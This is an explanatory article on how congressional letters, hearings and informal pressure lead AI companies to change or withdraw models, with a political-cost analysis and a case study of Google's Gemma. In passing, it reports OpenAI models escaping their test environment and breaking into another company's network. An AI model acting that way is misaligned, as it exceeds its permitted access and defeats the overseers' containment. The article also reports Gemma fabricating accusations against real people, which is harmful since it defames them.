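# How Legislators' Letters and Hearings Change the Behavior of AI Models

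## What letters and hearings are, and what a company can change in a model

Members of the United States Congress often use letters, hearings and public statements to press artificial intelligence companies to explain or change how their models behave. A model is the trained program behind a chatbot or an image generator. Usually no law requires the companies to comply, but they sometimes change the product anyway. In the autumn of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained to Google in a letter that its Gemma model had invented a criminal accusation against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for software developers, although no statute or court order required it to.

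Both parties use the method, sometimes together. *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed Google over the risks of AI in schools and asked it to explain its research. Very few people in Congress can order a company to do anything, though letters like these can read like orders. Those few can require it to provide information, but not to change its products.

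### Who in Congress can do what

The Constitution doesn't expressly give Congress the power to investigate, but the Supreme Court has inferred it from the power to make laws, since lawmakers need facts to legislate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), a committee must stay within the subjects its chamber has assigned to it, and its inquiry must serve a legislative purpose. Within those limits, a committee can question nearly any company and obtain records and testimony, but it can't use its investigative power to order a company to retrain a model or switch it off.

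A single member of Congress has the least power. Any senator or representative can write to a company, publish the letter, release a staff report, ask Congress's auditors to investigate, or hold an "ad hoc" hearing with willing witnesses. But the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* says individual members cannot hold official hearings or issue a subpoena, which is a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony. The ranking member, the senior minority member of a committee, can use committee staff and money for an inquiry but cannot compel an answer either.

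Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, faced that limit in August 2026. He and his colleagues wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath about a series of security incidents. Their party was in the minority, so they had to write to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to request hearings. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, called the letter a routing problem because only Johnson and the Republican committee chairs could schedule what it asked for. On the same day, Casar's office published letters to the companies themselves, with 23 numbered questions. Twenty-nine members signed the one to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, though the number of signatures made no legal difference.

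A committee chair's letter may look the same as any other member's, but the chair controls the hearing calendar and may be able to issue a subpoena alone. In the House, nearly every chair can now do so, usually after notifying the ranking member. House Republicans introduced this power in 1995, and Dan Burton used it to issue more than 1,000 subpoenas as chairman of the oversight committee, according to Rapallo (2026), in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*. Only two Senate panels let a chair issue a subpoena without the ranking member's consent: the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee. Until a chair issues a subpoena, the chair's request is as voluntary as anyone else's. Recipients have no duty to comply, Rapallo writes, "although they may want to avoid the potential future consequences" of refusing.

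The full committee can vote to issue a subpoena over its chair's objection. It can also hold official hearings. A House committee needs only two members present to take testimony, and a Senate committee needs one. Witnesses often testify under oath, and they have no right to cross-examine anyone or offer evidence. Each member of a House committee gets up to five minutes to question them, a format that favors pointed questions over technical answers.

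If a company defies a subpoena, the committee needs its full chamber to enforce it. The chamber can ask the Justice Department to prosecute the company for contempt of Congress, a misdemeanor that carries up to a year in prison, or it can ask a court to order the company to comply. This is rare, with Rapallo counting 23 floor votes on contempt from 1980 to 2022, and the chamber may decline. When a House subcommittee demanded the unused footage from a CBS television documentary, *The Selling of the Pentagon*, the network's president, Frank Stanton, refused. The full committee voted 25 to 13 for contempt, but the House sent the matter back to the committee, and several members worried about a chilling effect on the press.

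Some conduct is a crime even before a committee issues a subpoena. A willfully false statement in a committee's investigation can bring up to five years in prison, whether or not the speaker is under oath, so silence is safer than lying. Corruptly destroying or concealing documents to obstruct a committee's inquiry is also a crime, which gives some weight to the request to preserve records that many investigators include in their letters. House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2020) posted a typical request, sent by committee chairs to the White House and federal agencies, with the wording "construed as an instruction to preserve all documents." The same wording in a letter to a company would create no new duty on its own, but it would make it much harder for the company to claim later that nobody there knew Congress was interested.

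Members can also turn to agencies with more power. A committee that suspects a crime can refer it to the Justice Department, and any member can urge a regulator to open a case, but the agency decides whether to act. Congress could oblige a company to build its models differently only through legislation, which requires both chambers to pass the same bill and the president to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

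### The life of a letter

Legislators can get the idea for an inquiry from the press, constituents, whistleblowers, outside groups or, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2024) notes, the target's business rivals. Inquiries into AI companies often follow a news story, which can be about something the company itself disclosed. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broken into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The House Democrats' letters followed in August. On September 10, two days after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic announced his resignation over safety, two senators wrote separately to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

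In his letter, Hawley announced an investigation and asked for details of the attack. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for assessing its models. Both are letters of inquiry, meaning a legislator's written questions or demands, which a company may lawfully ignore unless a subpoena follows. Hawley's letter was backed by his chairmanship of a subcommittee with jurisdiction over disaster management, while Van Hollen wrote as a member of the minority.

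Legislators publish their letters quickly because much of the pressure depends on publication. Casar's office released its letters the day it sent them. Other offices wait a day and add a press release that opens with the best paragraphs. The company therefore has to answer reporters before it has answered Congress. OpenAI did this in September, when its spokesperson Nate Evans told the Associated Press by email that the company had already investigated and had published a detailed report on what it learned. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) included the statement alongside the senators' demands.

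The House Democrats gave the companies two weeks to respond, until August 24; a month is also common. These deadlines have no legal force, but they affect how quickly companies work. The National Law Review's *Before the Letter Arrives* (2026), a guide for corporate lawyers, says companies make critical decisions "in days rather than months" and lists treating a committee letter as routine correspondence as a common mistake. Its list of who should plan the response includes legal, government affairs, communications, investor relations and senior leadership, but not engineers. This group is better suited to handling a request for documents than a complaint about what a chatbot said to somebody.

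A company's reply depends partly on who else may read it. Congress makes no binding promise of confidentiality, and the chair who made a request also rules on objections to it, according to Covington's *Congress's Sweeping Power to Conduct Investigations* (2023). Covington is a law firm that defends companies in these inquiries and has some interest in making them sound alarming, but the lack of guaranteed confidentiality gives a company an obvious reason to keep internal test results out of a written answer. Much of the exchange then happens in private. Staff hold briefings by phone, and committees often settle for closed-door testimony or a limited set of documents, according to another law firm's guide, Baker Botts' *Investigations Toolkit*. Outsiders may be able to read the questions the day they go out but never see the answers.

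After the reply, the sender can let the matter drop, write again or escalate. According to JD Supra's *Congressional Investigations*, a chair starts with a letter asking for voluntary cooperation, then signals that a subpoena may come, then issues the subpoena, and then turns to contempt. Few inquiries get that far. Rapallo cites a two-year House investigation of drug prices that collected 1.5 million pages of non-public documents without a subpoena. The threat of one can still help secure cooperation. Outside Congress, the New York City Council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for an October 2026 hearing on AI safety, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear under oath, as Stan (2026) reported in *'These firms owe it to the public': NYC Council subpoenas SpaceXAI*.

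A letter can also lead to a bill. In the same week as the two senators' letters to OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced legislation to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, with Casar as the House sponsor. ABC News noted that even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry have failed in Congress for years. Such bills are therefore unlikely to pass, but legislators can send a letter without a vote.

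### What makes the channel informal

The informal channel is pressure by letter, hearing or public statement that creates no legal duty to change a product. A subpoena can legally require a witness to testify or hand over documents, but anything the members demand at a hearing about the model is still a request. Jawboning is a broader term for informal pressure by any official, including a president or agency head, to get a private party to do what the official cannot or does not order.

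Government can also change AI models in ways that work differently from letters and hearings, even when the result looks similar. A statute binds every company it covers, and courts enforce it. In an executive order, the president instructs federal agencies, and the order affects a company only through what those agencies do. Procurement rules set terms for selling to the government, and a company can avoid them by giving up the sale. The 2025 executive order against "woke AI" relies on procurement rules. State attorneys general can demand documents under consumer-protection laws and can sue. A lawsuit by an attorney general or a private person can end in a judgment that a company must obey.

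The closest example of a formal order at full strength came on June 12, 2026. The Department of Commerce used an export-control authority to direct Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those working inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. It restored Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners on June 26. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after negotiating with Anthropic in private.

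That episode led to a different type of congressional letter. On August 3, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to the secretaries of state, treasury and commerce and to three White House officials about access to frontier models, the most capable available. The letter contains nine questions and a 30-day deadline (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). The senators asked what standards the administration applies before it restricts a model, which legal authorities it relies on, and how a company can contest a decision. They accepted that the security concerns might be real but objected to the process, which they called opaque and ad hoc.

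This is traditional oversight, in which Congress checks how the executive uses powers that Congress gave it. No company had to answer, and the senators wanted no change to any model's behavior. A letter to Google or OpenAI uses the same format, but the recipient is a private company that holds no delegated power and may have broken no law. The August letter also shows that legislators worry about informal pressure when it comes from the executive branch. In the seventh question, the senators asked what authority officials had for any model changes they had "communicated—formally or informally—to a vendor," particularly under threat of a penalty. They also asked how the administration keeps a record of those changes under laws such as the Freedom of Information Act. That act does not apply to Congress, so the public cannot request a record of a member's own phone call to an AI company.

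Legislators followed up with the administration much as they do with companies. Sen. Mark Warner's office published the full text of the letter on August 4 with a press release, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). In October, Democrats wrote to the White House again, this time about an AI framework it had still not made public. In *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, Gold (2026) called this a sustained push for answers.

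### What a company can change

A company that decides to act on a letter can intervene in several places, which differ widely in speed, cost and depth. The most systematic comparison is in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026). Ball and Hackemann worry that alignment methods, which make a model behave as its makers intend, serve a censor equally well. They grade three layers of intervention by how hard each would be to misuse. The grades also apply to a company fixing an honest mistake, because the tools work the same way whatever the purpose.

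| | Pretraining data filtering | Post-training | Controls at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pretraining pipeline | Model weights | Running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

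These are the two researchers' judgments, not measurements. The researchers give no times or costs, so the ones below are estimates. The table also leaves out access and age limits, which change who can use a model but not what it says. Companies often try these limits first.

Withdrawing access to a model is the fastest change a company can make. Anthropic did it within hours in June. It takes almost no engineering work, though losing customers may cost the company a great deal. Everyone can see that the model is gone, and it stays unavailable for as long as the company wants. Open-weight models are the exception, because anybody can download their trained parameters and run them. Gemma is an open-weight model, so taking it off a website does not affect the copies already on other people's computers.

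Age limits block only some users, so the company has to identify them. Asking for a date of birth takes days to set up and stops few determined teenagers. A system that checks identity documents or estimates age from how a person writes can take months to build and drives away some adults. An age limit lasts as long as the company enforces it. Outsiders can see the limit and try to get past it, but they cannot tell how many children the system misclassifies as adults.

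An output filter is a separate program that blocks or replaces a model's answers. An engineer can add a list of forbidden words in an afternoon. A trained classifier, which recognizes a topic however the user phrases it, takes specialists perhaps weeks to build and requires some extra computing on every conversation. The filter doesn't change the model itself, so the fault returns if the company removes the filter. Users can sometimes see a filter working. In an example that Ball and Hackemann cite, journalists at the *Financial Times* watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping, which was then replaced by a refusal, presumably because the finished text had set off a filter.

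The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, is even easier to change. A company can rewrite it in minutes, at almost no cost and without special expertise, and can reverse the change just as easily. Small edits can have large effects. Changes to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company, apparently moved its answers toward his political views, and an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led it to praise Hitler. Some companies publish their system prompts, but when a company does not, outsiders can see only that the model's answers have changed.

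A behavior policy is a company's written account of how its model should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Rewriting a paragraph takes a few hours of staff time and some internal argument. If the company publishes the policy, it is the only layer where the public can read the company's intention in plain words. But new text doesn't affect a model already in service until the company puts it into a prompt or trains on it. The model can also change without any change to the policy.

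Most of a model's manner comes from post-training, which follows the first, general stage of training and teaches the model how to answer and what to refuse. In the best-known version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the main model is trained to give answers that the second model predicts people will like. The behavior this process rewards is the training target, and a company can change it by choosing different examples or different people to judge them. Some methods train from written guidelines, which a company can also change. Ball and Hackemann consider this easier because it avoids collecting new preferences. A focused round of post-training might take days or weeks and a moderate amount of computing, plus tests to check that nothing else broke.

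The result is stored in the model's parameters and persists whatever the prompt says, although later training can erase it and skilled users can sometimes get around it with careful prompting. The company also has to carry it over to each new model. In China, where the government mandates such changes, regulators reportedly require developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. An American company that retrained its model after a senator's call would leave no such specification. Companies rarely publish their post-training data, so an outsider has to ask the model the same questions before and after retraining, then guess which of several simultaneous changes made the difference.

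The deepest change a company can make is to the pretraining data, the enormous body of text from which a model first learns language and facts. Filtering something out of this data means training a new model from the start, which takes months and can cost well over $100 million for a leading model. This is also the most durable change, because a model cannot produce information that was missing from its pretraining data unless later training or the user supplies it. The change is nearly invisible because the gap looks like ordinary ignorance. Pretraining data can also carry censorship into a model without anyone deciding to put it there, as when Western models give censored answers in Simplified Chinese because the text available in that language has already passed through state controls.

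Legislators usually allow two weeks or a month for a reply, which is not enough time for any company to make changes at this depth. Such deadlines favor access limits, filters, prompts and policy text, with at most a quick round of post-training. Policy text does nothing by itself, but the other changes are also the easiest for a company to reverse once the senator has moved on.

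## Why companies act without a legal order

When a letter or hearing moves a company, it is usually because the company expects something worse if it refuses. Economists call that expected loss a political cost. Cuny, Kim and Mehta (2022), in *Political Costs and Strategic Corporate Communication*, describe the reasoning: public anger gives politicians a motive to regulate, so a company that calms the public lowers its own risk. A simple inequality captures the choice. A company complies when

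C < Δp × L + B

C is the company's cost of making the change, including engineering time, lost sales and any loss of product quality. L is what a harmful law or investigation would cost the company, and Δp is how much the change lowers the chance of either one. B is the bad publicity the company avoids. Executives rarely have firm numbers for any of these, so the inequality is more useful for sorting their reasons than for predicting a decision.

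Δp is how much a company's action changes the chance of a law, which is easy to confuse with the chance of the law itself. If a bill will pass whatever a company does, the company gains little by placating its sponsor. Laws also apply to whole industries, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to act. If Google repairs a model and Congress loses interest in legislating, OpenAI benefits without doing anything. A letter that names one company weakens this reason to wait, because that company alone faces the headline and the possible investigation.

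### A worked example

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a senator complains that a company's chatbot gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice. The company estimates a 5% chance of a law or investigation that would cost it $2 billion. It could add an output filter and a warning notice, or train a new model from scratch on different data.

| | Filter and notice | New model |
|---|---|---|
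| Cost of the change | $3 million | $150 million |
| Remaining chance of a law or investigation | 4% | 3.5% |
| Expected loss avoided | $20 million | $30 million |
| Bad publicity avoided | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total benefit | $30 million | $40 million |

The company adds the filter and doesn't train the new model. It would probably make the same choice even if retraining were much cheaper. If retraining cost $25 million, it would be worth doing without the filter. But once the filter is in place, there is no more bad publicity to avoid, and retraining lowers the remaining chance only from 4% to 3.5%, which is worth $10 million.

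This result assumes that retraining reduces the political risk only slightly more than a filter does. That seems realistic, since a senator's staff can test a filter in ten minutes but can't see what happened in training. If outsiders could confirm that retraining worked, it might cut that risk to 1%. Retraining would then be worth $60 million on top of the filter, and the company would pay the $25 million.

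Some letters work without a threat, because the company may not have known about the fault and might have fixed it for any customer who complained. But a company that gives in easily may get more letters, a drawback that engineering budgets don't account for.

### Share prices and advertising

Most of the evidence on what congressional attention costs companies comes from event studies. These compare a share's return around an event with its normal return, and treat the difference as investors' estimate of how much the event changed the company's value.

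*A source of new information?* used this method on 99 publicly traded firms whose representatives testified in 117 congressional hearings between 2000 and 2005. Share prices fell, with the largest falls for politically sensitive firms and for hearings in the Senate. When all the conditions that made the fall larger were combined, the estimate reached 1.6%. That is half a standard deviation in daily returns, so even an unusually damaging hearing moved these shares less than many ordinary days did. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 1.6% fall would still be $16 billion, many times the cost of training a leading model. But the company could avoid only the part of that loss that depended on its own behavior, and nobody knows how large that part is.

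Jason Ridge of the University of Arkansas and three colleagues found the opposite. In their study of 622 testimonies by representatives of Fortune 500 companies between 2004 and 2014, investors responded favorably. Walton College's *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony* (2019), a summary from Ridge's own university, reports that the gains were larger when the witness was high-ranking, the testimony was long, or the committee had direct jurisdiction over the industry. More surprisingly, they were also larger when regulatory risk was high or the members' tone was hostile. Ridge and colleagues treat an invitation to testify as a sign of political influence, which investors like.

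Both findings can be right. The two samples overlap by only about two years, and the earlier one covers the accounting scandals that began with Enron, when congressional hearings were rarely friendly to the companies called. Fortune 500 companies are also the most likely to have enough influence to shape a bill. Cuny and colleagues note that some hearings are friendly, held to give a firm good exposure or to gather information, and that these are more likely to be one-off events. Gains could therefore appear in a sample with many friendly hearings and losses in one with many hostile hearings.

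Timing probably matters too. Investors usually know about a hearing in advance, so the share price may fall before the chief executive testifies and then rise if the testimony goes well. Facebook's shares rose about 4.5% on the first day of Mark Zuckerberg's testimony in April 2018, after weeks of losses over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. This would explain why hostile hearings helped in the Ridge study, but not why prices fell in the earlier one.

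Tweets give cleaner evidence, because researchers know to the second when each one appeared. *Using Social Media to Identify the Effects of Congressional Viewpoints* (Bianchi, Gomez Cram and Kung, 2021) covers 11,602 tweets from 2013 to 2020 in which members of Congress gave an opinion about one of 454 companies. Critical tweets lowered the company's share price within minutes, and supportive ones raised it. The effect was about four times larger over a full day, grew for two more days and did not reverse.

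About 43% of the tweets concerned policy, and these had much larger effects than the others, whose effects were small and only marginally significant. Prices also moved more when the tweet came from a committee member on the day the committee met. So investors seem to care little about a legislator's annoyance unless they can infer something from it about a future law. In the inequality, that suggests the threat of legislation or investigation usually outweighs the publicity, at least to shareholders. It also suggests that a letter from a senator with no relevant committee seat and no bill carries much less weight than one from a chair.

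Share price movements show that investors expect congressional attention to affect profits, but a company can lose 1% of its value without changing its product. There seems to be no comparable study of how firms respond to congressional letters. Such a study would be hard to do because Congress keeps transcripts of hearings but no central register of members' letters, and many of the replies stay private.

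The closest evidence comes from Cuny and colleagues, who studied what industries did after hearings. They examined 450 testimonies by 213 corporations between 2015 and 2019, focusing on industries that had to testify at least three times in a year, which usually means that Congress is considering regulation. These industries then advertised more, and the increase was 132% greater in the home districts and states of the politicians who oversaw the hearings than elsewhere. It was also greater in election years and after hearings with more negative language. The researchers found that the result was not due to politicians joining the committees that oversee their local industries.

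In 2018, while Zuckerberg was facing Congress, Facebook ran an advertising campaign called "Here Together," which promised that the company would "do more to keep you safe." Advertising like this can lower the chance of regulation without any change to the product. A repair therefore has to satisfy the inequality and also be a better use of money than advertising or more lobbyists.

### Comic books, records and video games

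Congress has obtained changes from other media industries without passing a law. In April and June 1954 a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held hearings in New York on crime and horror comics. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham testified that comics contributed to delinquency. William Gaines, who published some of the goriest titles, said a cover showing a severed head was in good taste for a horror comic. The subcommittee never proposed federal censorship, but by the end of October the publishers had formed a trade association and adopted the Comics Code, under which reviewers checked each issue before it went on sale.

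An earlier code, from 1948, had achieved very little, but the 1954 code worked because many wholesalers refused to carry comics without its seal. Most of the publishers who adopted it also had little to lose, since they sold superheroes, romance and funny animals. Gaines soon gave up his horror line. The code banned vampires and werewolves, as well as depictions of police officers, judges or government officials that created disrespect for authority. The rule about officials seems to have had little to do with protecting children from gore. Cities and states were restricting comics at the same time, so the pressure didn't come only from Congress.

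The record companies gave up less. In 1985 the Parents Music Resource Center, co-founded by Tipper Gore, asked them to rate albums by type of content, such as sex, violence or the occult. By August, nineteen companies had agreed to some form of warning. The Senate Commerce Committee, on which Gore's husband Al sat, held its hearing on September 19. Its chairman, John Danforth, said the purpose was not to promote legislation. On November 1 the industry agreed with the group to put a single general warning about explicit lyrics on albums or print the lyrics instead.

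The musician Frank Zappa told the committee that the companies were giving in because they wanted Congress to tax blank cassette tapes, which would have compensated them for home copying. Zappa couldn't prove the motive, but his argument fits the inequality well. Congress can withhold a law an industry wants as well as pass one it fears, so L should include both. The companies had made their first concession a month before the hearing, which suggests that the hearing itself did less than it seems to have done.

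The video-game case has the clearest threat. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing in December 1993, and more in 1994, on violent games, including *Mortal Kombat* and *Night Trap*. In February 1994 they introduced a bill to create a federal rating commission unless the industry produced acceptable ratings itself. The companies founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which began rating games that September, and the senators dropped the bill. The companies knew exactly what would end the threat, so Δp was large.

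The ratings gave parents more information about the games but did not make the games milder. Nintendo had removed the blood from its version of *Mortal Kombat* and lost sales to Sega, whose version let players restore the blood with a code. When the sequel came out in September 1994, Nintendo left the blood in.

### The September 2026 Senate draft

AI companies faced a more serious threat in September 2026. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of AI models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The bill would also give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care," requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators were John Thune,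 the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

Under one version of the proposed pact, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The terms were not settled. The negotiators had published no text, and Cruz had already canceled one committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

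A power to block releases would greatly raise L. A fine is a known expense, but a company that can't release its newest model may lose customers to a rival within weeks. The risk was real, since Anthropic had already lost the use of two models for part of June under an export-control order.

Such a law seemed unlikely to pass soon. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) found no bill with enough support to pass. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies that "they can self-police," and President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax," according to the same article. The Senate talks had stalled by September 29, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that no committee would act before the November election. A Republican objection also blocked a separate AI safety bill from Mark Warner, according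 to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

Companies also stood to gain from the draft because it would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. A company worried about facing different rules in every state might accept federal testing in exchange. For that company, L is smaller than it first appears and could even be negative. In that case the bill, like the blank-tape tax, is a favor that Congress could withhold.

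The draft bill affects some letters much more than others because it deals with catastrophes, such as somebody using AI to design a biological weapon. It strengthens the 2026 letters to OpenAI about its security incidents, since a company might make the bill look less necessary by controlling its autonomous agents more tightly. Stopping a chatbot from insulting a senator would barely change the bill's chance of passing, unless the senator is one of the negotiators.

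Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, proposed requiring independent evaluations of leading AI companies and making them liable for the harm their products cause, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*. He also wants to change the Senate procedures that let bills stall (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

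Hickenlooper put the new Democratic majority at up to 56 seats. That is fewer than the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster, and far too few to override a veto from Trump. A strict law is therefore more likely than it was in September, but still unlikely. From January, however, Democrats will chair the committees, so they will be able to issue subpoenas and schedule hearings, which they could not do in August. If companies respond more readily to letters in 2027, these new powers will probably be the main reason.

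Hickenlooper also suggested a select committee on AI to keep a "constant spotlight" on the technology. Cuny and colleagues left nearly all select committees out of their study, reasoning that they generally can't write legislation and so can't impose political costs. A select committee on AI might therefore generate publicity without threatening companies much, unless the Senate gave it unusual powers.

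### Two quieter requests

In the best-known cases, the company gave way, which makes the informal channel look more effective than it is. Two sets of letters from 2026 are more ordinary. On January 16, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Six days later, Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies about advertising in chatbots. He asked whether users could opt out of the test and whether a sensitive conversation, such as one about mental health, could shape the advertisements they saw later. He also asked OpenAI to promise that it would not let advertisers influence the chatbot's training without clear disclosure. The deadline was February 12.

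OpenAI began showing advertisements to some American users on February 9, three days before the deadline. It labeled them, kept them separate from the chatbot's answers and excluded users under 18. OpenAI had announced all of these protections before Senator Markey sent his letter, which lists them (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Dropping the advertisements would have cost OpenAI a new source of income from its many non-paying users. Markey belonged to the minority party, and his letter mentioned no bill or penalty.

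On February 4, Anthropic announced that its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of advertisements, which was the best answer Markey could have hoped for. It would very likely have done so without his letter. The announcement accompanied Super Bowl commercials that mocked advertising in chatbots, and Anthropic had almost certainly begun work on those before the letter arrived. Staying free of advertisements also gave it a selling point against a competitor.

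In the second set of letters, senators asked for even less. On July 29, Kirsten Gillibrand of New York and Mark Kelly of Arizona wrote to companies including OpenAI and Microsoft about older and disabled people who use chatbots as companions. The letters, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), describe a 76-year-old man with possible cognitive difficulties who was fatally injured while traveling to meet a chatbot that had claimed to be a real person. The senators requested users' ages in seven bands over three years and asked whether the companies track hospitalizations, financial losses and deaths. They also asked about safeguards against scams and gave the companies until August 31 to answer.

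It isn't clear what the companies replied or whether they changed anything. The letter to OpenAI contained no request for a change, so the company could have answered it fully without altering its chatbot. Gillibrand wrote as the senior minority member of the Special Committee on Aging, which can study a problem but can't send a bill to the Senate floor. The inequality would predict a polite written response at most. Most accounts of what Congress can achieve by asking include Meta's new rules for teenagers who use its chatbots, which the company announced in 2025 amid a much louder outcry. They rarely include letters like Gillibrand and Kelly's, and without a count of such letters nobody can say how often asking works.

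## Withdrawing a model and repairing it: Google's Gemma

Markey, Gillibrand and Kelly mostly asked companies for information, but in October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Google to change a model. Google took the model off one of its websites within hours of her letter becoming public, but did not change the model itself. The case helps distinguish withdrawing a model from repairing it, two responses that news reports often conflate.

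### The hearing and the letter

Gemma is a family of small open-weight models that Google gives away for developers to use in their own products. Blackburn first complained about it on October 29, 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that Republicans had called to condemn government pressure on technology companies. The accusation in the hearing's title, as recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Shut Your App* (2025), is that "Uncle Sam" "jawboned Big Tech into silencing Americans." Republicans meant the Biden administration, which had pressed companies to remove posts about COVID-19. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of the hearing, committee chairman Ted Cruz promised a bill that would give people a remedy when their own government targets their speech. Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, testified that the company makes its own decisions about content and that "sometimes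 that means we tell the government no."

Blackburn used part of her time to complain about Gemma's answers about Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist from Tennessee who was already suing Google for defamation. Gemma had generated a false accusation of child rape against him. When someone then asked it whether Blackburn had publicly defended Starbuck, it answered yes and gave links to articles that didn't exist. Erickson replied that language models are known to "hallucinate," the usual term for presenting false information as fact, and that Google was working hard to reduce the problem. Blackburn told him to shut the model down. He said that he wasn't familiar with her examples and that Google would follow up.

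Her demand was roughly the kind of informal pressure the hearing was meant to condemn. But one senator has much less power over Google than a president does, and that difference also matters in law.

The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, about a second example. When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma answered that during her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee state senate, a state trooper had alleged that she pressured him to get her prescription drugs and that their relationship included non-consensual acts. No such trooper or accusation exists, and her campaign was in 1998. Gemma again provided links, which led to error pages and unrelated news stories.

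In the letter, Blackburn gave Google until November 6 to explain how the answer arose, which tests and filters should have prevented it, and what the company had done about political bias, which she blamed for the error. She also asked how Google would "remove the defamatory material from Gemma" and stop the model from producing similar falsehoods.

Google probably had no stored accusation to delete when it received the request to remove the material. A language model writes an answer by predicting one fragment of text after another, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get a different answer the next time. Google could, however, change Gemma's tendency to answer this type of question when the model had no facts to draw on.

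Blackburn didn't specify which version of Gemma gave the answer, or with what settings. *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* notes that AI Studio lets users adjust a model in ways that can make falsehoods more likely, and that nobody knows how the senator came across this one. These details would help an engineer reproduce the error, but they don't excuse it. Her question was leading, but an ordinary voter might type the same thing.

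### What Google removed

The letter became public on Friday, October 31, when Fox News published Miller's *Senate Republican demands Google shut down AI model over false rape allegation* (2025). Google responded on X that night. The post didn't discuss the letter's specifics, according to a TechCrunch article reprinted in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025). Google wrote that it had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio and had never intended the model for this. It was therefore removing Gemma from AI Studio but keeping it available through the API, which lets developers' programs send the model questions and receive answers.

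Google described Gemma as a tool for developers and researchers that was never "meant for factual assistance," according to Fortune's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025). It withdrew the model to "prevent this confusion," according to Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* (2025), which noted that people already had to declare themselves developers to use AI Studio.

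The letter and the publicity around it very likely caused Google to remove Gemma from AI Studio. Starbuck's lawsuit is another possible cause, but Gemma had stayed in AI Studio while the lawsuit was under way. Google might also have noticed independently that non-developers were using Gemma, but it would be a considerable coincidence for that to happen on the same Friday.

The removal closed one way of reaching the model. By the weekend, people could no longer type Blackburn's question into AI Studio, but developers could still send it through the API. Anyone could still download Gemma, and copies already in circulation would produce made-up accusations as often as before. In its post, Google did not announce any retraining, new filter or corrected version.

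The explanation about non-developers also does not explain the remedy well. A member of the public is more likely to come across Gemma in a developer's application than on a website for developers. Those applications run on the API or on downloaded copies, and Google restricted neither. The removal mainly made it harder to produce embarrassing answers on a page with Google's name on it.

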